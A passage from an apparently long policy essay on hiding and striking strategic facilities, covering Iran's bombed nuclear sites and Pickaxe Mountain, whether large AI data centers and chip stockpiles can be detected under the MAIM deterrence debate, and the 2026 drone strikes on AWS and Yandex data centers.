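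The vehicles may have been clearing rubble, closing the tunnel more securely or taking something out. Grossi said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that the uranium had stayed near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. In July, Yeung (2026) reported for CNN in *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s secretive facility* that Israel believes Iran moved part of it to another mountain, near Natanz. No inspection has confirmed either account, and in November 2026 the IAEA still could not say where any of Iran's enriched uranium was.

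On November 13, 2026, the IAEA reported that it did not know the exact location of the new enrichment plant at Isfahan or whether the plant held any nuclear material. Iran had told the agency about the plant on June 12, 2025, and inspectors were due to see it the next day, when Israel attacked. Diplomats have said they believe it is in the tunnel complex, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has said only that the plant was "subjected to" attack.

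### What inspectors lost

Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency withdrew them for their safety, and on July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Inspectors returned to Bushehr at the end of August. The IAEA reported that by late February 2026 they had visited every undamaged site at least once, except a power plant in early construction. Iran did not let them into any bombed site. An agreement signed in September 2025 would have covered those sites too, but Iran ended it in November.

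The strikes gave Iran back some of its secrecy. It had given up much of that secrecy for the partial protection that inspection offered, and it had less reason to do so once its enemies had bombed the inspected plants. Iran has accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for the attacks. Since February 2021, inspectors have also had no access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, so nobody outside Iran has a reliable count of the machines it could install in a new plant.

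Secrecy burdens Iran too. Its security services arrested more than 700 people accused of spying for Israel, according to Rodgers, and some surviving scientists reportedly no longer trusted their own bodyguards. Rodgers expects this distrust to slow any attempt to rebuild. In November 2026 the US State Department was offering up to $20 million and possible relocation for information about Iran's nuclear work. In the earlier leak formula, such a reward raises *p*, the chance that any one person gives the secret away, while the arrests are meant to lower it.

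### The war that began in February 2026

American and Iranian negotiators met indirectly in Geneva on February 17 and 26, 2026, with Grossi advising on how to verify an agreement. Technical talks were due to begin in Vienna the following week, but on February 28 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Their first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

Nuclear sites were a small part of this war. The IAEA's June report describes damage at three of them:

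| Site | What the IAEA reported |
|---|---|
| Natanz | Damage to the entrance buildings of the underground enrichment plant by March 3, and later to other buildings |
| Khondab | Severe damage to the heavy-water plant, which Iran said came under attack on March 27 |
| Bushehr | Damage to a structure about 350 meters from the power reactor; Iran reported attacks on the site four times between March 4 and April 27 |

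The attackers had less to gain than in 2025 from bombing nuclear plants, because Iran had not repaired the ones they had already hit. Closing the entrances at Natanz again did make it harder to recover anything left inside. The hits near Bushehr are harder to explain as part of a campaign against a bomb, since a weapons program does not need that reactor. A mistake there could also have spread radioactive material across the Gulf.

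The heaviest fighting wound down in April. By then Iran had taken control of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and its drones had hit data centers in the Gulf as well as military bases. On June 17 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in which Iran promised to keep its nuclear program as it was. The ceasefire collapsed in July, and both sides resumed their attacks.

### Pickaxe Mountain

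By that summer, the United States was concentrating on Pickaxe Mountain, or Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, which neither country had bombed. Iran began building its underground centrifuge assembly plant there, about two kilometers south of Natanz, after the sabotage of 2020. Its location was never secret. Salehi announced the project, and anyone with commercial satellite photographs has been able to watch the construction since.

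The CSIS study covers six years of that construction. Its analysts mainly used a radar satellite, which sends pulses to the ground and measures how strongly they bounce back. Flat desert looks dark, while walls, buildings and graded roads look bright. The satellite works at night and through cloud, so the analysts could compare the same ground month after month. They checked the changes against ordinary satellite photographs, including sharper ones taken on July 9 and August 9, 2026.

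They found three phases. From 2020 until April 2024, crews dug heavily and laid out the site. Much less changed from then until January 2026, apart from a burst of work in late 2025, when Iran finished a security barrier around the whole site and extended several tunnel entrances. Since January 2026, the radar has picked up more activity on the roads than at any earlier time, on every route at once.

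CSIS concludes that in the latest phase Iran had probably moved on from excavation to building inside the mountain. Cutting new roads or tunnels exposes fresh soil, but in 2026 the area of bare soil shrank while the radar signal grew stronger, which suggests paving, vehicles and building materials. Photographs showed new concrete on the roads and around the entrances, and crews flattening or removing piles of spoil. The work continued during the period covered by the June memorandum.

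Nobody outside Iran knows how deep the halls are. CSIS mentions open-source estimates of 80 to 100 meters, while The Media Line's *Israeli Intelligence Says Iran Hid Centrifuges at Mountain Site* puts the complex under 90 to 137 meters of rock. The 80-to-100-meter estimates are based on the volume of spoil, which is a poor guide to depth because a tunnel produces the same amount of rock whether it runs level, upward or downward. A tunnel 500 meters long with a cross-section of 30 square meters leaves 15,000 cubic meters of spoil, or somewhat more once the rock is broken up. If the tunnel slopes down by one meter in ten, it ends about 50 meters lower than a level one would, but the pile outside looks the same in satellite images.

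It is even harder to tell what is inside. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Israeli intelligence believed Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges into the mountain the previous autumn (Los Angeles Times, *Trump says U.S. will bomb Pickaxe Mountain*, 2026). CSIS could neither confirm nor refute this. Its analysts saw only construction vehicles and no tightening of security inside the perimeter, so they doubted that the site was ready to enrich uranium. But Iran could store centrifuges in a tunnel long before it could run them there, and the trucks delivering them would look much like trucks carrying cement.

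Iran's foreign ministry said on July 22 that there was no nuclear activity at the site and that the American threats were based on an invented pretext, according to Infostart's *Donald Trump ijesztőt nyilatkozott az iráni háború kapcsán* (2026). Iran's president had said the previous September that only inspectors on the ground could determine what the site was for. The IAEA has asked for information and access, but Iran has reportedly never replied.

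### Why the United States had not bombed it

The rock is the most obvious reason. Vujanovic (2026), in *What is Pickaxe Mountain?*, reported in July that the site might be beyond the reach of American penetrators. CSIS describes it as deep in granite, with U-shaped entrance tunnels that stop a missile from flying straight in and weaken a blast. The attackers had found a weakness in Fordow's ventilation shafts. The builders of Pickaxe Mountain have had more than a year to learn from that attack, and public evidence doesn't show whether their own shafts are vulnerable.

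The United States also had few of the bombs left. It had used 14 in 2025, 12 of them on a single plant that American specialists knew extremely well, and was still replacing them in 2026.

In February, the American military seems to have still been looking for a method it fully trusted for attacking Iran's deepest sites. Four days before the war began, a Pentagon official signed a $1.2 million emergency contract to repair an underground test facility at White Sands in New Mexico, according to Ynet's *Iran accelerates construction at deeply buried nuclear site* (2026). Three sources told CNN that a test planned there was connected with Iran's deepest sites. Trevithick (2026), in *Work At Underground Test Site A New Indicator Of Possible Strikes*, treated the work as a sign that an attack on Pickaxe Mountain might be coming.

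There may also have been little worth hitting. If the halls were still unfinished, bombing early would have destroyed little more than concrete, and the United States could safely wait, as the attacker does in the earlier model when it watches a slow program.

### The case for striking and the case against

Trump began threatening the site in July 2026, promising "a nice big fat shot right near the front door". Cruise missiles could hit the entrances, as at Isfahan, without having to get through the mountain, and CSIS thinks the Pentagon might prefer this to its penetrator bombs. If Israel is right about the centrifuges, closing the tunnels would cut Iran off from much of the equipment that survived 2025, before it could connect the machines and feed them the 60% uranium.

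Waiting to attack also gives Iran time to harden its sites. A site is easiest to damage before its concrete is finished, as at Watten in 1943, and Iran has been adding concrete to the entrances of Pickaxe Mountain for months. An attack that would close those entrances in 2026 may fail in 2027.

CSIS argues that bombing can damage or temporarily disable the site but cannot end the program, because Iran could move the work to one of its many other underground facilities. It calls bombing Iran every few months "insufficient and unsustainable" and thinks only an agreement that inspectors can verify is likely to last. Some experts quoted by the Los Angeles Times wondered whether the talk about Pickaxe Mountain was preparing the public for a ground war, since ending the program by force might require troops.

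The record since June 2025 gives some support to both sides. Bombing stopped enrichment at every known plant, and as far as anyone has reported, those plants were still idle 16 months later. That delay is substantial, and longer than the most pessimistic early estimates. But the attackers did not destroy the uranium enriched to 60%, they no longer know where it is, and Iran kept building at Pickaxe Mountain throughout. The United States and Israel could probably keep Iran's known plants closed for as long as they were willing to keep bombing them, much as the Allies kept the Leuna oil plant nearly idle. Air strikes are much less useful against containers of uranium in an unknown tunnel or a small, undiscovered plant.

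An agreement would also be difficult. Inspectors would have to account for uranium that nobody has checked since June 2025, some of which may be under rubble, and Iran would have to believe that letting them in would not help a future attacker choose targets. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said in September 2026 that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The agency's board voted 23 to 3 that month to report Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China can veto any action. Two weeks later, Iran's president said the country would accept verification as part of a wider deal.

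No such deal had been reached by mid-November. Pickaxe Mountain had still not been attacked in early November, according to Outlook India's *Trump’s Pickaxe Mountain Threat*. Trump had ruled out using a nuclear weapon on it, and in an interview on November 2 he said that American forces could deal with it "in literally one hour" if talks failed, though he saw a very good chance of an agreement (Republic World, *Trump Threatens Strike On Iran's Pickaxe Mountain*). Ten days later he suggested that the United States didn't need an agreement.

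On November 15 Iran's deputy foreign minister said that inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and the United States had met Iran's conditions. Two days later American aircraft struck a missile site on Qeshm Island, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that on November 19 the United States, Britain, France and Germany again pressed Iran to let the inspectors back in. By then inspectors had been shut out of the bombed sites for 17 months.

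## Whether a large AI project can be hidden, 2025–2026

Iranian drones hit data centers in the Gulf in 2026, during a war that AI had not caused. Some strategists think governments may one day attack data centers to stop a rival's AI project, much as Israel attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, published a paper arguing that states will do this. They called the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear deterrence.

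Their argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task. A state that alone controlled such a system might develop weapons that no other state could resist, and a state that lost control of one would endanger everyone. Rivals would be in danger either way, so they would threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin by secretly spoiling a training run, the long computation that produces a model's weights, and in the extreme might destroy data centers. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the same authors, describes a scenario in which China is on the verge of an AI that improves itself and the United States threatens cyberattacks on Chinese data centers.

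*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defense of MAIM, compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, whereas MAIM threatens a state over what it is building, even if that state has not attacked anyone.

China might not want to attack American AI projects even if it were losing the AI race. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, an American research organization, makes this point in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Chinese leaders might be content to let American companies develop the technology first, then copy it and put it to better use. In that case they would want spies inside American projects, and sabotage would only delay the work they hoped to copy.

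### Can a rival see it coming?

A government that plans to stop a rival at the last moment has to know when that moment has arrived. In a critique published soon after the MAIM paper, Mueller and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, doubted that it could. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates their argument that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that AI development has no obvious threshold at which to attack. On this view, each side would watch the other with growing suspicion, which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

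The RAND critics also doubted that the threat was credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They did not expect the threat to deter either, because a state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway and may as well carry on and hope to finish first.

An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point contrasts detecting the first superintelligence with detecting the first Soviet nuclear test. In 1949 American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive dust from the explosion on paper filters, yet some senior American officials still refused to believe that the Soviet Union had a bomb. The first superintelligence would probably leave no comparable trace, and experts might disagree for some time about whether it existed.

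Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives several reasons why a rival's AI progress is hard to observe. Chips and data centers are the easiest things to count, but a better algorithm can matter as much as more chips. Progress may also come in bursts, faster than intelligence agencies can report it. An observer would have to watch a dozen or more American laboratories working on advanced models, some of them at several sites. Spying adds another problem, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the work too.

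Arnold's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a model called R1 in January 2025. R1 had cost much less to develop than leading American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them, even though DeepSeek had been publishing its research.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they argue that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and that states would face them even if nobody had proposed MAIM. To reduce the dangers, they would have governments discuss what they will not tolerate, escalate sabotage in known steps, and eventually inspect each other's data centers. They also propose a specific trigger, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves.

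This reply is a fair answer to who is to blame, but it does not solve the practical problem. In the earlier model of the attacker's decision, poor detection led to attacks on states that had no program. The same could happen with AI, and a recursion would be harder to detect than a reactor because it happens in software.

The longer a recursion lasts, the more likely a rival is to discover it in time to stop it. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could be over in days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja point out that most projections give it months to years. Suppose a rival has a 20% chance each month of discovering that a recursion is under way. Its chance of discovering the recursion before it ends is 93% if the recursion lasts a year, 74% if it lasts six months, and 11% if it lasts two weeks. The rival also needs time to convince its leaders and carry out an attack, so its chance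 of stopping the recursion would be lower.

*Refining MAIM*, a paper from MIRI, a Berkeley research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, tests the proposal against standard conditions for deterrence and concludes that MAIM in its current form does not meet them. One condition is a clearly communicated red line. Hendrycks and Khoja don't think the line has to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. But a government that launches a cyberattack knows it has done so, while a company whose AI systems do 90% of its research may honestly disagree with a foreign government about whether it has crossed the line.

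There may be no single decisive moment in AI development for rivals to miss. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, with years between a discovery and its use. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt that one country could get decisively ahead, since the United States and China seem to be only months apart. If they are right, rivals have less need to know exactly how far along the other side is, because being wrong for a few months would not be disastrous. But Mueller warns that leaders will act on what they believe about AI, which may be the more frightening account.

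### What satellites can recognize

A large AI project needs a building full of chips, whatever is happening in the software. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small that building must be for outsiders to be unable to find it. They work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, and are interested in enforcing international limits on AI, but an attacker looking for targets would face the same problem.

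The size of an AI project can be measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022. Each H100 needs roughly one kilowatt, including its share of the power for cooling and other equipment, so a site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts (MW). Almost all of that power turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat stands outdoors, where a satellite can photograph it.

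| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling equipment | Data centers at least this large, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary commercial air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW data center fits in about 2,000 square meters, and few buildings that small have a tower. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. But the country has nearly six million commercial buildings, so well over 100,000 of the smaller ones have a tower, and a tower on a small building isn't enough to identify a data center. Analysts also have to look at the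 type and number of towers, because those at a data center are bigger than the units on a typical roof.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect sites above 10 MW unless somebody has deliberately hidden them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. The direct evidence is thin and comes from a program that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, wrote in 2025 to classify buildings as data centers. The program recognized every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed every smaller one, but there were only four of those, of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

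The program failed in all four attempts on small sites, so the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate on them runs from zero to 60%. The test also included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it cannot show where in that range detection starts to fail. The 10 MW figure depends at least as much on the engineering of cooling towers as on Clymer's results. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

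Searching a country for a data center is also harder than recognizing one in a picture. A program that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would flag nearly 6,000 commercial buildings in the United States alone. Analysts had the same difficulty with tunnels. Epoch AI, which maps large AI data centers from satellite photographs, permits and company documents, is more cautious about size. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch AI's warning that it may miss obscure sites and that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. The 100 MW threshold is ten times the size at which Clymer's program began to fail.

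Electricity records could reveal a data center that looks ordinary from above, because data centers use nearly the same amount of power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. If satellites had a 70% chance of finding a site, power records had a 50% chance, and the two were independent, there would be an 85% chance that at least one would find it.

Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also have steady electricity demand, though, as do the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified, which average about 75 MW each. An investigator also needs the electricity company's cooperation, which a hostile state would not allow. Vibration and noise sensors have to be close to the building, so they can confirm a suspicion but are of little use for searching.

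All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say they cannot rule out a state hiding facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. They have no tests to support this range, and nobody has publicly reported finding a large secret AI data center to check it against.

### Counting chips

Investigators can also trace where AI chips went after they were made, because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of the most advanced chips, three firms make the special memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The same method would be nearly useless against centrifuges if Kemp is right that almost any state can build its own.

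Epoch AI counted about 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, a figure that Koopmanschap and Barten use. It traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming the companies and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

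The limit rules out little, because a million chips would be enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each. One such site needs only 0.05% of the world's supply, so ruling out even one would require a global count accurate to within one chip in 2,000. For a secret project in China, the more relevant total is the 1.1 million chips attributed to that country. A site of 10,000 would use less than 1% of those and a site of 100,000 about 9%. Chip accounting is therefore much better at exposing a very large secret project than a small one.

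Observers can also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the 20.2 million chips (about three million) to particular buildings. It had looked only for very large sites, so a government with more staff could surely do better. Still, a company might spread a million chips across dozens of sites, and an attacker would need the addresses.

Keeping track of new chips is easier than finding old ones. If inspectors followed each chip from the factory to a monitored data center, hidden sites could use only chips made before the tracking began, which would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible today because there are few factories to watch, and in the worst case governments could stop production. But tracking requires the cooperation of the countries where the factories are, and two rivals preparing to sabotage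 each other may not manage to arrange it.

### What a small project could do

Epoch AI estimated the largest AI data center operating in September 2026 at about 946 MW. A 10 MW site would be about 1% of that. How useful such a site would be to a state depends on whether it wants to build something dangerous or get ahead of everyone else.

Some proposed international agreements would ban training runs above a certain number of calculations. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second at the precision normally used for training, and a well-run project gets perhaps 40% of that. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach three of the limits that Koopmanschap and Barten collected.

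| Site | 10<sup>24</sup> calculations | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents (100 MW) | 7 hours | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 10,000 (10 MW) | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 (1 MW) | 29 days | 9½ months | 79 years |

A site too small for satellites to find reliably could thus break the two stricter limits within a month or so, but it could not realistically break the loosest one. In 100 days the 10 MW site could do about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, somewhat more than outside estimates of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. DeepSeek reported training the model underlying R1 on 2,048 chips in about two months, which would have taken only about 2 MW by the one-kilowatt rule. The company also needed chips for earlier experiments, so its whole effort was larger than the final run.

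Better algorithms will let a small site do more. Suppose the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, though real progress is uneven. A model that takes 10<sup>27</sup> calculations today would take about 3.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> in three years, and the 10 MW site could train it in three and a half months instead of eight years.

More efficient chips have a similar effect, because satellites detect cooling equipment rather than computing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a data center in Nebraska that held an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents in September 2026 and used 237 MW for its computers. Epoch AI expects it to reach 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. At that site, 10 MW of computing power would then support about 22,900 H100-equivalents, up from about 8,400 in 2026. If the detection threshold stayed at 10 MW,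 the amount of compute that could go undetected would almost triple in two years.

The same trends also help the leading projects. If algorithms improved threefold each year, a 10 MW site with 1% of the largest site's power would need about four years to match what the largest can do now. If it could also replace its chips often enough to keep up with the improvement expected in Omaha, it would need just under three years. By then the leaders would also have better algorithms and chips, and probably much bigger data centers. If the largest site's power tripled every year, the 10 MW site would fall from 1% of that power to about 0.1% in two years.

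This makes a small hidden project a poor way to win a race for dominance, which is the main fear behind MAIM. Such a project is a more serious problem for an agreement to keep a particular ability, such as designing a dangerous virus, out of everybody's hands. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, notes that the cost of reproducing an ability tends to fall once somebody has demonstrated it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More groups can then afford it, so inspectors would have to look for smaller sites in more places each year.

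Theft could make a small project more competitive. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, and a state that copied a leading model's weights would skip the most expensive part of the work, needing only enough chips to run and improve the model. A small project with a better method might also overtake much larger ones if the recursion depended more on ideas than on chips. Nobody knows how much compute automated researchers would need for their experiments. If they need a great deal, which seems likely given how much human researchers use, the biggest data centers will keep most of their advantage.

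### Known buildings, unknown work

Syria's reactor stood alone in the desert, and once analysts had seen inside, they could think of few innocent explanations for it. A very large data center is much easier to find, but its purpose is harder to determine, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions, recommend videos, train a new model or do military research.

Epoch AI can estimate the Omaha site's power, cost and chip types, but it labels its listing of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative". According to 404 Media, Epoch's researchers have said that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it or how much they use, because AI companies rent capacity from the large cloud companies.

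Arnold describes how misidentifying an AI project could start a conflict. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing toward superintelligence, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States would then sabotage a commercial project, and China might retaliate. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, acknowledges this danger and calls for states to find ways to distinguish threatening projects from data centers that run consumer services. Arnold doubts that governments would make this distinction accurately and in time.

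The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe see the same difficulty as one reason ordinary arms control will not work for AI, according to the editors' summary of their chapter in Kreps and colleagues. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and visible plants, whereas military and civilian AI often do the same things on the same machines. An inspector who could tell them apart would therefore also learn a great deal about a country's economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree to make military systems recognizably different, for example by using distinct hardware, but a state that benefits from the confusion would have little reason to join.

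An attacker who knows of 20 large data centers but not which one houses a threatening project is in a similar position to a Soviet planner facing the MX shelters. If each attack has a 95% chance of destroying its target, attacking five sites at random gives about a 24% chance of stopping the project. To raise that to 95%, the attacker has to attack all 20. The other 19 may be serving banks, hospitals and private customers, and unlike the empty MX shelters, they pay for themselves.

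The comparison works less well for the biggest projects. A training run that needs half of a country's AI chips could not be at just any of 20 sites, because only the largest site or a group of large sites can support it. It would also take chips away from paying customers, who might notice. Commercial use therefore gives the most cover to projects that need a modest share of a country's compute, but these are less likely to produce a decisive lead unless algorithms improve a great deal.

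Inspectors inside the building could learn much more. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which inspectors would watch the chips through tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that it gave the declared result. If doubts remained, the inspectors could have the chips switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a system to be enough for sites inspectors know about and consider undeclared sites the harder problem. But some of the monitoring tools are still unproven, and the Iranian case suggests that a government may stop admitting inspectors once it thinks their visits help an enemy choose targets.

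### Fewer people who could talk

People with access to a building are often the best source on what it is for, as at Al Kibar and Los Alamos. Koopmanschap and Barten's survey of proposed agreements covers whistleblower protection, staff interviews and monitoring of where AI researchers work. A group of well-known scientists who suddenly stop publishing or leave their jobs might be as revealing as the absence of physics papers that Flyorov noticed in 1942.

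AI systems that do research could weaken this evidence. Suppose 2,000 people understand what a secret AI project is trying to do, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing it in a given year. The earlier leak formula gives about an 18% chance of at least one leak that year. If AI systems did most of the research and only 200 people needed to understand the project, the chance would fall to 2%, and with 50 people it would be 0.5%.

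Those figures are probably too low for a project that grew out of a commercial company. AI researchers change employers often, talk to colleagues elsewhere and sometimes have strong views about the dangers of their own work. At the highest rate that Grimes estimated, 2.45 in 10,000, a staff of 2,000 would have a 39% chance of a leak each year, and a staff of 200 about 5%. At either rate, cutting the staff by nine-tenths makes a leak much less likely.

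Speed would also help keep a project hidden, since every extra year gives outsiders another chance to discover it. A small nuclear program usually has to go slowly, but a small AI project might be able to move quickly.

A state would need more chips for each human researcher it replaced with AI, however, and past a certain size the extra power and cooling make the building easier to find. Cutting staff from 2,000 to 200 might force the state to move from a site that often goes unnoticed in satellite images to one that is usually recognizable. Construction workers, electricians and chip suppliers would still know that the place existed, though few would know what it was for.

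A smaller staff would therefore help a large project mainly by hiding its purpose, which satellites and chip counts are worst at revealing. A rival would have to depend more on breaking into the project's computers. AI researchers record nearly everything they do in writing, and a spy who got into the network could read those records without persuading anyone to talk.

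## Burying, spreading and defending AI data centers, 2025–2026

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third data center, in Bahrain, and damaged it. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing over the internet. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which advises the data center industry, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies.

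AWS said the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. The drones may have destroyed few of the computers. In the worst-hit building, 14 racks of rented servers were out of action and five more were affected, according to an internal AWS document that Business Insider obtained and Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* (2026) summarizes. A large data center has hundreds or thousands of racks, so if that count was complete, AWS lost the use of the building mainly because its structure, power and cooling failed.

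Several large Emirati banks, two payments firms and Careem, a ride and delivery service, reported disruptions. AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones", which have separate buildings, power and cooling so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the UAE, more than the design allowed for. The third kept running, but some of its services were impaired because they depended on the other two, according to an AWS statement in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*.

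All the zones in a region lie within 100 kilometers of each other, according to WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). That keeps the data links between them fast but puts them within reach of the same attack. Having several zones protected against a fire or a broken generator in one of them, but a war could disable several at once.

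Copies in other regions helped much more. Careem moved its systems to another region overnight and reported full service the next day. But TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* points out that customers had to arrange remote backups themselves. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that AWS advised customers to move out after the March strikes. Most had done so by the time a second Bahraini zone failed in April, which made the whole region unavailable.

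Two days after the first strikes, AWS said recovery in the UAE was making progress. By April 30, neither the UAE nor the Bahrain region could support customers' applications, and AWS had stopped billing for both and expected repairs to take several more months (The Telegraph India's *Amazon services halted in Bahrain, UAE due to damaged cloud regions*). In mid-September, it announced that it could not restore Bahrain or one of the UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that customers permanently lost data they had kept only there. In late October, almost eight months after the attack, AWS was still replacing equipment in the UAE.

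Some of the delay came from the war rather than the original damage. Drones disrupted the Bahrain region again on March 24, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz made heavy electrical and cooling parts slower and more expensive to deliver. The Allies had similarly kept the Leuna oil plant nearly idle with repeated attacks.

### Yandex's supercomputers

Ukraine's attacks on Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, hit buildings where the company trained AI models, which brought them closer to the case that worries AI strategists. On October 8, 2026, drones started a fire at Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, where Yandex kept two of its three AI supercomputers. They hit a data center at Kaluga the next day and, on October 11, one at Vladimir that housed the third supercomputer. President Zelensky said the attacks were a response to Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, so they were not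 preventive strikes.

Yandex had five or six data centers in Russia, depending on the report. Two of the six shut down completely, according to Antoniuk's *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (2026). Yandex restored most of its important cloud services within days by moving them to undamaged sites, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Ukraine tấn công các trung tâm dữ liệu Nga* (2026). A financial analyst quoted in *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026) warned that moving services would stop working if the attacks continued. According to the same article, the owner of a small dating app could not reach his backup because it was also in Yandex's cloud.

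Ukraine was less exposed because its network is more dispersed and AWS holds more than 15 petabytes of data for over 60 Ukrainian government bodies, according to Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex y desató apagones digitales* (2026). Russian military bloggers complained that their country's "sovereign internet" law made it hard for companies like Yandex to keep backups abroad.

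Accounts conflict on whether the supercomputers were damaged. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on an investigation by T-invariant, says that Yandex cooled its servers with outside air, which drew soot into them. According to the report, cleaning will take up to half a year, and replacing damaged chips will take years because of sanctions. Yandex said on October 26 that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Both sides have reason to distort the facts, and no outsider has inspected the machines.

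If Yandex's account is right, it did what Iraqi engineers did in 1991 when they carried machinery out of buildings at Tuwaitha. Its supercomputers were small enough to move. By the company's own 2021 figures, they had about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips in total, roughly equivalent to 1,200 H100s. Google's Omaha data center had about 165 times as much compute in 2026, and nobody could quietly move a site of that size in a few weeks.

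### Heat and rock

Burying a data center would protect its chips from drones like these. But a 100 MW site must release about 100 MW of heat while it runs, however deep it is.

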